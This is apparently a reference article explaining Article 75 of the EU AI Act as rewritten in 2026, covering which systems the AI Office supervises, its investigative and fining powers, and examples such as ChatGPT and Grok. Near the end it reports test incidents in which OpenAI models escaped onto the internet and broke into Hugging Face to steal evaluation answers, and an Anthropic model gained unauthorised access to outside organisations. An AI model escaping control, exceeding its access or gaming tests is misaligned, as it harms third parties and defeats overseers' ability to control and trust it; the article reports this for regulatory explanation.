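# Article 75 of the EU AI Act: how the AI Office supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models

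## What Article 75 is and how it was rewritten in 2026

Article 75 of the European Union's AI Act determines who supervises an AI system when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. For example, a company might train a large language model, build a chatbot on top of it and offer the chatbot across the EU under its own name. National authorities check most AI products, while the European Commission oversees the companies that make large models, so this chatbot falls under both areas of oversight. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission alone has checked that such systems comply with the law, acting through its AI Office, with some exceptions for particular sectors.

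The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. An AI system is the working product, which infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as text, predictions, recommendations or decisions. For example, a chatbot is an AI system that runs on a language model. A general-purpose AI system runs on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, as most chatbots can.

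A provider develops an AI model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a bank answers customers with a chatbot it bought from a technology company, the bank is the deployer and the technology company is the provider.

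Providers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and only the Commission enforces them. Its enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, started a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The AI Office does this work. It is not a legal entity separate from the Commission, and the Act's references to it are legally references to the Commission.

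National authorities handle most of the system track, where the rules depend on what a system does. Some practices, such as harmful manipulation, are illegal. Chatbot providers must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, or those tied to products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Each Member State must have at least one market surveillance authority to check whether systems comply. These authorities draw many of their powers from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Market Surveillance Regulation, which is the EU's general law on policing products. One authority in each country is also the single point of contact for the Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for systems that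 the EU's own institutions use.

This division is easy to apply when one company makes the model and another makes the system. But many of the best-known AI products come from companies that do both, so the legislators needed a special rule for them.

### The 2024 text

The original Article 75 had three paragraphs, and only paragraph 1 dealt with cases where the same provider had developed both a general-purpose AI model and the AI system based on it. It gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" of that system with the Act. For this purpose, the Office had all the powers that market surveillance authorities have under the Act's enforcement section and the Market Surveillance Regulation.

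Paragraph 2 covers general-purpose AI systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. A chatbot that can rank job applicants would be one. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate the system. It must also inform the other national authorities and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the Member States together. The paragraph does not require the model and the system to come from the same company.

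Paragraph 3 dealt with national authorities' access to information about general-purpose models. For example, a start-up might build a recruitment tool on another company's model. A national authority investigating the tool may need facts about the model that the start-up does not have and the model's maker will not give. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get this information and still cannot finish its investigation, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant to deciding whether the high-risk system complies.

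Paragraphs 2 and 3 survived the 2026 rewriting word for word.

The legislators explained in recital 161 that they wanted "to avoid overlapping competences". (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create obligations of their own.) Where one provider supplies both the model and the system, the AI Office should supervise the system at Union level, and national authorities remain responsible "in all other cases". Recital 162 adds that having the Commission enforce the rules on models makes the best use of expertise gathered in one place. The same reasoning applies fairly naturally to a chatbot whose model the AI Office already has to examine.

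### What paragraph 1 left unclear

Paragraph 1 did not quite achieve the aim set out in recital 161, because it gave powers to the AI Office without taking any away from national authorities.

Other articles in the same chapter made this worse. Article 73 required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the Member State where the incident occurred, with no exemption for systems under the AI Office. Article 74 assigned a bank's high-risk systems to its national financial supervisor, and certain systems for policing and border control to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. Article 79 required any national authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presented a risk to evaluate it. So a bank that trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring tool on it could have answered to both the AI Office under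 Article 75 and its financial supervisor under Article 74. Recital 161 was good evidence that the legislators wanted a single supervisor, but a company facing two would have had to argue this without a clear provision in the articles to rely on.

The bigger gap was that the 2024 Act had no specific provision for the AI Office to impose fines when it supervised an AI system. The Act required Member States to lay down penalties for breaches in general, with upper limits in Article 99. It also let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models and the European Data Protection Supervisor fine EU institutions. If the chatbot in the opening example had failed to tell users that it was AI, the AI Office could have investigated, but its power to impose a fine was open to dispute.

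The phrase "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" does not clearly include the power to impose penalties, because national authorities do so under rules laid down by their own Member State, and the Commission has no Member State to lay down such rules for it. The Commission evidently did not think the general wording was enough. In the recitals to its amending proposal, which opens with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, it argued that the law had to define further which powers under the Market Surveillance Regulation the AI Office should have, including the ability to impose penalties.

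### From proposal to Regulation

The Commission published that proposal, COM(2025) 836, on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Much of it concerned delay, as Member States were late in designating authorities and technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The Commission listed central oversight of many AI systems among its simplification measures. It prepared no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, a description that understates the move of supervision from national authorities to Brussels. The Commission expected its new tasks, which included a testing scheme for innovative systems, to need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed internally.

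Under the redraft, the AI Office would be "exclusively competent", so no other authority would have parallel powers to supervise the systems concerned or enforce the Act for them. The Commission also extended the article to AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission already supervised them under that law.

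The proposal contained much less detail on fines. The Commission proposed to define the AI Office's powers later in an implementing act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself to put a law into effect, instead of writing them into the Act. The limits on fines in Article 99 would have applied, and companies would have kept the basic procedural rights in the Market Surveillance Regulation. But the Commission would have written the rules for its own investigations and penalties after Parliament and the Council had finished their work.

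The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, delivered a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. Redrafting in the Council and negotiations with Parliament then changed the design. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the powers, fines and safeguards in the law itself, in four new articles. Article 75a contains the powers of investigation, Article 75b lets companies offer binding commitments, Article 75c covers fines and other payments, and Article 75d protects the rights of companies under investigation. Implementing acts are left with details such as access to the case file and time limits.

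The legislators also changed the scope. The proposal required the model and the system to have the same provider, but the final text also covers different providers within the same undertaking, the economic unit to which companies in a corporate group can belong. It keeps the proposal's exception for systems related to products under Annex I and adds others, including certain systems for the justice system and for critical infrastructure. National authorities can now formally ask the AI Office to act on a suspected infringement, and the Office must reply within four months.

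In recital 31, the legislators wrote that the scope of the AI Office's "exclusive competence" over systems "should be refined", as if the 2024 text had already created it. That reading of the 2024 text fits recital 161 better than it fits the old paragraph 1.

The legislators completed the last stages quickly because, according to recital 46, most of the AI Act was about to start applying. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

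### Replaced six days before it applied

The 2024 version of paragraph 1 never applied. The original Article 113 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, set 2 August 2026 as the general start date. Some parts had other dates, such as 2 August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models. Article 75 is in Chapter IX, which was not among those exceptions, so it was due to start on that general date. The new wording replaced the old on 27 July 2026, six days earlier.

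The amending Regulation did not change the general date of application, so the new paragraph 1 and Articles 75a to 75d, which are also in Chapter IX, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for the AI Office's exclusive competence. Commentary on Article 75 from before the amendment therefore describes a power that the AI Office never had the chance to use.

Many of the requirements the AI Office will eventually supervise do not apply yet either. The same Regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to products under Annex I. Until then, paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 75 have little to apply to, because both depend on high-risk uses. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission's press release for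 the August start, lists the transparency duties and the prohibited practices as the newly enforceable rules for systems. The AI Office can therefore already act if our chatbot hides from users that it is AI or manipulates them in a way the Act forbids.

The table compares the 2024 text with the law as it now stands.

| | 2024 text (never applied) | Text in application since 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
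| Scope | Systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them | Also covers providers within one undertaking, and systems that are or form part of very large online platforms or search engines; sectoral exceptions for same-provider and same-undertaking systems |
| Nature of the power | Power to monitor and supervise, with no express exclusion of national authorities | Exclusive competence to supervise and enforce |
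| Sanctions | No express power for the AI Office to fine providers of systems | Fines by the AI Office within the limits of Article 99, and periodic penalty payments |
| Duties of national authorities | Cooperate with the AI Office on suspect general-purpose systems that have a high-risk use | The same duty, plus active assistance to the AI Office, including during inspections |

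## Which AI systems fall under the AI Office

An AI system comes under the AI Office if it meets either of the two rules in Article 75(1). Point (a) covers a system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or a provider in the same undertaking, developed both. Point (b) covers a system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The wording now in force, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 75*, has four exceptions to point (a) and none to point (b). It also limits both rules to providers and a small group of deployers.

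### When one company makes the model and the system

Point (a) applies only to systems built on a general-purpose model, and many AI products don't use one. For example, a bank might train a small model that only flags suspicious card payments. Point (a) would not apply, even though the bank developed both the model and the system, because the model has one narrow purpose.

The model and the system must also come from the same provider or undertaking. If a start-up rents access to a large developer's model and builds a legal assistant on it, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the assistant. The Commission described this division in slides on its original proposal, which went to Member States as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

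The national authority can still look at how the model behaves. Each Member State has to set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test new AI products under supervision. The Commission explained in a later set of slides, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), that a national sandbox may test the model's behaviour as part of the assistant but may not assess whether the developer complies with the rules on models. National sandboxes cannot take systems under Article 75(1). The AI Office may set up its own sandbox for those systems under the new Article 57(3a), as the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex shows.

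If the developer buys the start-up, the two companies will normally become one undertaking. The AI Office then takes over supervision of the assistant, even though the assistant itself has not changed.

Heavy retraining could have the same effect. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is only indicative. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the start-up's changes would have to use more than 10^24, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The start-up would then be the provider of both the modified model and the assistant. Article 75 does not mention modified models, but its wording fits this case well enough to put the assistant under the AI Office.

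Article 75 is harder to apply when the model's provider and the system's provider are linked only by partial ownership. During the negotiations, Parliament wanted to cover providers in the same "group of undertakings", but the final text uses the Council's preferred term, "the same undertaking". Article 75 does not define this term. The AI Office will probably start from EU competition law, which treats two companies as one undertaking when one has decisive influence over how the other behaves on the market.

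If a software company owns a quarter of an AI laboratory and sells an office assistant that runs on the laboratory's model, national authorities would usually supervise the assistant, because a quarter of the shares would not usually give the company decisive influence over the laboratory. A right to appoint most of the laboratory's board could give it that influence and bring the assistant under the AI Office. The AI Office would therefore have to read the shareholder agreement as well as the share register.

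The wording is also awkward to apply to products that use several models, because point (a) refers to "the model" in the singular. For example, if an assistant sends easy questions to its maker's own model and hard ones to a partner's, Article 75 does not settle whether the in-house model is enough to bring the whole assistant under the AI Office.

### The four exceptions

In recital 31, which appears in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators explained that national authorities should keep certain systems, in particular where specific sectoral supervision exists. Three of the four exceptions depend on what the system is for:

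- **Products under Annex I**, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The exception covers the whole annex, so it still includes machinery, which the 2026 Regulation moved from one section of the annex to another.
- **Critical infrastructure** (Annex III, point 2), such as a safety component in an electricity grid. The Presidency of the Council of the EU proposed this exception during the negotiations.
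- **Administration of justice** (part of Annex III, point 8), such as a tool that helps judges research the law. The same point lists systems meant to influence elections, but the exception does not extend to them. A model maker's tool for swaying voters would stay with the AI Office.

The remaining exception covers systems "provided by" police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, but only to the extent that they "fall under Article 74(6)".

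The word "provided" narrows the exception a lot. If a model maker sells the police a tool for sorting evidence, the model maker is the provider and the exception does not apply. The AI Office supervises the model maker, and a national authority supervises the police as deployer. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes the exception as covering systems used for law enforcement, which is broader than the legal text. Few police forces train large language models, but a force could benefit from the exception only if it, or its undertaking, was the provider of both the tool and the general-purpose model inside it, because point (a) would not otherwise apply.

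#### The reference to Article 74(6)

The reference to Article 74(6) looks like a drafting mistake. The European Commission's *Article 74* shows that paragraph 6 covers only financial institutions. It places their high-risk systems under the national financial supervisor if the systems are directly connected with the financial services those institutions provide. Police and border systems are in paragraph 8, so the exception, read literally, sets a condition that two of the three groups it names can never meet.

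The drafting history suggests how this happened. In the Council of the EU's third draft, the list ended with financial institutions "subject to requirements regarding their internal governance" under EU financial services law. That condition plainly applied only to the financial institutions. The final text replaced it with the reference to Article 74(6), worded to apply to "those AI systems", meaning all of them. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), the Presidency's note on the third draft, presented police, border, judicial and financial bodies alike as cases where national authorities remain competent.

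A court would therefore have good reason to apply the condition only to banks and leave police and border systems with national authorities. This reading is inferred from the provision's purpose and history, and its grammar is evidence against it.

#### A bank with its own model

For banks, the reference works but produces some odd divisions. Imagine a bank that trains its own general-purpose model and builds three products on it:

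- A credit scorer for loan applicants is a high-risk system directly connected with a financial service, so it goes to the financial supervisor.
- A recruitment tool is also high-risk, but hiring staff is not a financial service. It falls outside Article 74(6) and goes to the AI Office.
- A customer chatbot is closely connected with financial services but is not normally high-risk, so it goes to the AI Office too.

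Even the credit scorer may fall under the AI Office for now. Article 74(6), the exception for banks, covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission told Member States in its Council of the EU slides that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. For credit scoring, that date is 2 December 2027. By this reasoning, the exception covers nothing before then. The legislators probably did not intend this, but it makes little practical difference because the strict requirements for credit scorers do not apply yet either.

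### Systems inside large platforms and search engines

Point (b) has no condition about models or their makers, so a system that is part of a designated platform or search engine falls under the AI Office even if it runs on a narrow model or comes from an outside supplier. The Commission had designated 28 platforms and search engines by 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

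Article 75 does not define "integrated into". A chatbot that users open from a social network's own menu is a clear case of integration, but an app downloaded from an app store is much less clear. The AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google Play and the Apple App Store, under the Digital Services Act, how they keep such apps off their services, treating the stores as a route by which people reach the apps. An app that runs separately after download is probably not "integrated" into the store, so if its maker built it on another company's model, a national authority would enforce the ban against the maker.

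#### Do the exceptions apply here?

Suppose a large online marketplace builds a credit scorer into its checkout through a regulated lending subsidiary. The exception for financial institutions in point (a) would leave the scorer with the financial supervisor. But point (b) also covers the scorer and has no exceptions, so on its wording the AI Office would supervise it. The same would apply to a symptom checker that counts as a medical device and is built into a search engine.

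The literal reading, that the sectoral exceptions apply only to point (a) and not to the platform rule, is the stronger one, though no court has ruled on it. The exceptions were already under point (a) alone in the Council's third draft, so their placement is unlikely to be a last-minute mistake. The legislators also justified the platform rule separately in recital 32, without mentioning sectoral exceptions. The arguments against this reading are that the financial supervisor has the expertise and that recital 31 favours sectoral supervision.

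#### Two laws, one supervisor

Recital 32 also describes how the AI Act should work alongside the Digital Services Act. Very large platforms and search engines must already assess and reduce the risks of their services and undergo independent audits. These duties are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems inside those platforms and search engines. The Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion, including on whether the AI Act prohibits a practice. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

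The two sets of officials work for the same institution, but under recital 32 they may use information from one law's proceedings to enforce the other only if the undertaking agrees. They must also respect the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same conduct. Article 75 does not repeat the consent condition, so the condition's exact legal force is uncertain.

### Which companies the AI Office supervises

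The AI Office has exclusive competence over the provider of any covered system, but over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider.

One product can therefore have two supervisors. Suppose a model maker sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, and an unrelated supermarket chain uses it to rank applicants. The AI Office supervises the model maker, and a national authority supervises the supermarket. If the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the AI Office could examine the model maker's data and testing once the high-risk rules apply. The national authority would examine whether the supermarket followed the instructions and had a competent person overseeing the results. Each supervisor may need records from the company that the other supervises.

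If an online marketplace installs an outside supplier's customer-service bot, point (b) puts the supplier under the AI Office. The marketplace is only a deployer and is not part of the supplier's undertaking, so a national authority supervises its use of the bot, while the Commission supervises the same marketplace under the Digital Services Act. This split fits poorly with the coherent supervision that the legislators promised in recital 32, but the wording leaves little room for another reading.

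The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the AI Office, supervises EU institutions, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. Article 75(1) does not list this exception, but recital 31 excludes systems that EU institutions place on the market, put into service or use. Read literally, the recital would remove a commercial chatbot from the AI Office's supervision once an EU official used it at work. The sensible reading is that the European Data Protection Supervisor checks the institution's use of the chatbot, while the AI Office continues to supervise its provider.

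### ChatGPT

OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models inside it, so ChatGPT falls under point (a). None of the exceptions covers a general chatbot.

ChatGPT has also fallen under point (b) since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. That is more than three times the threshold for designation.

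But people also use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear whether the designation covers those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess under the Digital Services Act.

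The Commission's description of ChatGPT suggests that Article 75 applies to the whole product. In a statement that Pinsent Masons quote, the Commission called ChatGPT an AI system and "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". If the AI system is the search engine, then it "constitutes" one under point (b), including the parts that never search. This is an inference from a press statement, and a court might decide otherwise because the user numbers cover only search.

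The AI Office already supervises all of ChatGPT under point (a), so whether point (b) covers more than search matters only in cases that point (a) excludes. For example, if OpenAI added a feature that counted as a medical device, point (a) would leave it to national authorities, and the AI Office would supervise it only if point (b) covered more than search. The designation also makes the "first point of entry" from recital 32 apply, but not immediately, because OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties under the Digital Services Act.

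### Grok on X

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, develops both the Grok chatbot and the models behind it, so point (a) applies. People can also use Grok inside X, a designated very large platform, so point (b) applies to that version too. A version outside X would be covered only by point (a).

Whether X comes under the AI Office when it deploys Grok depends on its relationship with xAI. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) describes both as Musk's companies. Musk announced in March 2025 that xAI had bought X, so the natural conclusion is that they are one undertaking, although having the same owner does not automatically make two companies one undertaking.

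In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The outcome was still pending in early December.

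The case shows a weakness in relying on platforms' own risk assessments. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok, even though she concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system. If a platform leaves an AI system out of its assessment, the Commission has nothing to examine at the "first point of entry", and the AI Office would then have to start from its own powers under the AI Act.

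The AI Office could not use its Article 75 powers against the Grok images that caused the scandal, because they date from before Article 75 applied and before the ban on such systems took effect. It can act if Grok has lacked adequate safeguards against producing such images since 2 December 2026. If recital 32 is followed, however, it could use evidence from the existing investigation only with the company's agreement.

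## What the AI Office may investigate, order and fine

When the AI Office supervises an AI system, it does so in place of a national market surveillance authority and starts with that authority's powers. Article 75a gives it the enforcement powers in the AI Act's chapter on market surveillance and in Articles 14(4) and 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The rest of Articles 75a to 75d adds some powers and limits others.

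Most of the powers in Article 14(4) are investigative. An authority can demand documents and technical data, ask about suppliers, enter business premises unannounced, and buy a product under a false identity to take it apart. It can also order a company to end a breach, ban the product if the company does not, and impose penalties. The corrective measures in Article 16(3) include bringing the product into line with the law, warning users, stopping sales and recalling the product. These lists suit toys and electrical goods better than software, so the AI Act has its own definitions of some terms. Recalling an AI system includes disabling it for customers who already have it, while withdrawing one means stopping further supply.

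Recital 33 explains how the general powers and the new articles fit together. Where the new articles set conditions for using a power, the AI Office may not use a related general power to avoid them. For example, Article 14(4) contains a general power to impose penalties, but the AI Office cannot use it to fine a company without the preliminary findings that Article 75c requires. Where the new articles do not change a power, as with the corrective measures in Article 16(3), the AI Office can use it as it stands.

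### Opening a case and getting information

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion sells a companion chatbot built on its own model, and a user complains that the chatbot insisted it was human. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the supervisor, in this case the AI Office. The Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can also act on its own initiative or after a national authority refers a case.

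The AI Office can ask questions before it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. It needs those grounds to open a formal investigation, and it must notify the company when it opens one.

It can ask for information in two ways:

- **By simple request.** The company does not have to answer. If it does, the AI Office can fine it for incorrect or misleading information.
- **By decision.** The company has to answer, and the AI Office can impose daily payments until it does. The company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

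In both cases the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

Articles 75a and 75c are not quite consistent on fines for incomplete answers. Under Article 75a, the AI Office warns a company about these fines only when it requests information by decision. Article 75c allows them for incomplete replies to "a request", which could mean any kind of request. It is fairer to read Article 75c as covering only requests by decision, because a company that answers voluntarily would otherwise risk a fine it had not been warned about.

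Article 74 gives supervisors access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to check the high-risk requirements and other tests have proved insufficient. A companion chatbot is not normally high-risk, so these rules would not help in our case, and the AI Office would have to rely on Article 75a(6). That provision lets it order any company under its supervision to give access to an AI system, explain it and preserve relevant data and documents.

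It is unclear whether "access" to a system can include its source code. Recital 33 suggests that it cannot. The conditions on source code would make little sense if the AI Office could avoid them for the systems the Act considers less dangerous.

Article 75a(8) also limits the AI Office to using the information it collects under that article for the purposes of the AI Act. Unlike recital 32, this rule is binding and has no exception for consent. As worded, it would prevent the AI Office from giving the chatbot company's answers to the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, even if the company had no objection.

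### Inspections and the national judge

If written answers are not enough, the AI Office can inspect the company remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers. They can also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The AI Office can enter premises only in the EU. If a chatbot's developers work in California and the company has only a sales office in Dublin, inspecting that office may reveal little about how the chatbot works. The AI Office would then depend more on information requests, remote inspection and its power to order access to the system.

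In Member States that require a judge's permission for an on-site inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the company is involved. But the judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful. EU competition law divides review between national judges and the Court in much the same way. If the company resists the inspection, national authorities must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary.

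Anonymous testing is harder to fit into these rules. The obvious way to check our complaint is to open an ordinary account and ask the chatbot whether it is human. Article 14(4) allows authorities to obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74(5) lets them do so remotely. But Article 75a(4) refers to Article 74(5) in its rules on inspections, and it requires the AI Office to tell the provider what an inspection is about. If an anonymous chat counts as a remote inspection, the AI Office would have to announce it, which would defeat the purpose of testing anonymously. Using a public product as an ordinary customer is probably not an inspection, although this is not explicit in the text.

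### Findings, commitments and orders

Before deciding that the company has broken the law, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings and explain what measures are being considered. The company can then defend itself, and normally has at least ten working days to respond under Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which also applies here.

The company is also entitled to see the AI Office's file, under terms the two negotiate. If they cannot agree, the AI Office sets the terms. The company has no right to see internal documents or the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities.

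The company can try to end the case by offering commitments under Article 75b. For example, it might offer to display a permanent notice that the chatbot is AI and to retrain the chatbot so that it never claims otherwise. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the facts change materially or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Article 75b does not require the company to admit a breach, so a settlement could leave the legal question unanswered.

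If there is no settlement and the AI Office finds a breach, it must adopt a non-compliance decision. It can order the company to fix the problem within a reasonable period and report what it has done. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it closes the case.

Withdrawal or recall would be excessive for a missing notice but might suit a system that produces child abuse material. The AI Office can order such measures under Article 16(3), but it must first notify the national authorities whose markets the order would affect. Among the things that daily payments can enforce, Article 75c lists corrective actions under Article 16 separately from non-compliance decisions. This suggests that the AI Office could order a withdrawal without completing the full Article 75c procedure, which could matter in an emergency. The company would still have its rights under Article 18, though in urgent cases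 the AI Office could hear the company after acting.

The AI Office must publish its commitment and non-compliance decisions, with the names of the parties and any penalties. The company can challenge these decisions before the Court of Justice. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines and daily payments, so it can replace the AI Office's figure with its own, including a higher one.

### How large the fines can be

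Article 75c applies the ceilings on fines in Article 99 of the AI Act. Each ceiling is a fixed amount or a percentage of the undertaking's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The table shows the ceilings for our company, which has a turnover of €10 billion.

| Conduct | Ceiling | Maximum for the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
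| Most other breaches, including disobeying an order or breaking a binding commitment | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| Continued refusal to comply (daily payment) | 5% of average daily turnover | About €1.4 million a day |

A chatbot that claims to be human breaks a transparency duty, so the maximum fine would be €300 million. If the company had designed it to manipulate lonely users in a way the Act prohibits, the maximum would be €700 million. If the company has not complied, the AI Office can also charge it the full cost of enforcement, including staff time.

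The ceiling for daily payments is badly worded. Article 75c(5) caps each day's payment at 5% of the previous year's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Read literally, the second alternative would allow 5% of annual turnover every day, or €500 million a day for our company. After two days, the company could owe more than the maximum fine for a prohibited practice. The sensible reading is that "average daily" also applies to turnover. The company's average daily turnover is about €27.4 million, so the cap would be about €1.4 million a day. The Digital Services Act uses the same phrase in its rules for very large platforms, but its general rule on daily payments clearly refers to average daily turnover.

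For small and medium-sized enterprises, each ceiling is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 Regulation extended this rule to small mid-caps (companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized), except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of up to €35 million for a prohibited practice but only €3 million for hiding that its chatbot is AI.

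The AI Office can also impose fines, up to the same 3% ceiling, for breaches that Article 99(4) does not list. One example is failing to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system, once that duty applies. For systems under national supervision, the penalty for such a breach depends on each Member State's rules. A company supervised by the AI Office therefore faces one ceiling instead of potentially 27 different ones.

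It has five years from a breach to use these powers, or five years from the end of a continuing one.

### What the AI Office can enforce against systems now

As of December 2026, these powers mostly serve to enforce the Act's prohibitions and transparency duties. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 Regulation added bans on nudification apps and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, both of which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

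The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that other software can detect them. Providers whose generators were already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking.

The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems tied to Annex I products. The second date will rarely matter to the AI Office, because it supervises Annex I systems only through the rule on very large platforms and search engines.

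Even then, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 could therefore stay outside the requirements until its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside it might count as such a change, but the Regulation does not specify whether it does.

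### Separate powers over models

When the AI Office investigates a general-purpose model as such, it acts under Articles 88 to 94, not Articles 75a to 75d. It can request information, evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce risks or take the model off the market. Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% ceiling does not apply to any model breach.

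These articles let the AI Office examine the technology more closely, but they do not let it enter premises or impose daily payments. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the AI Office demand the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal how the Commission is testing the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before these powers began, access depended on the provider's cooperation. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

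The Implementing Regulation also gives the company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and lets its outside lawyers and experts see most of the file without redactions. But the European Commission based the regulation only on Articles 92 and 101, so none of it applies to an Article 75 case. Article 75d allows a similar measure for AI systems.

### The information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

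The AI Office's first enforcement work arose from two incidents in the summer of 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July.

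Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, but does not name the providers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as under investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents that the companies voluntarily supplied to be insufficient.

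#### Which powers the AI Office used

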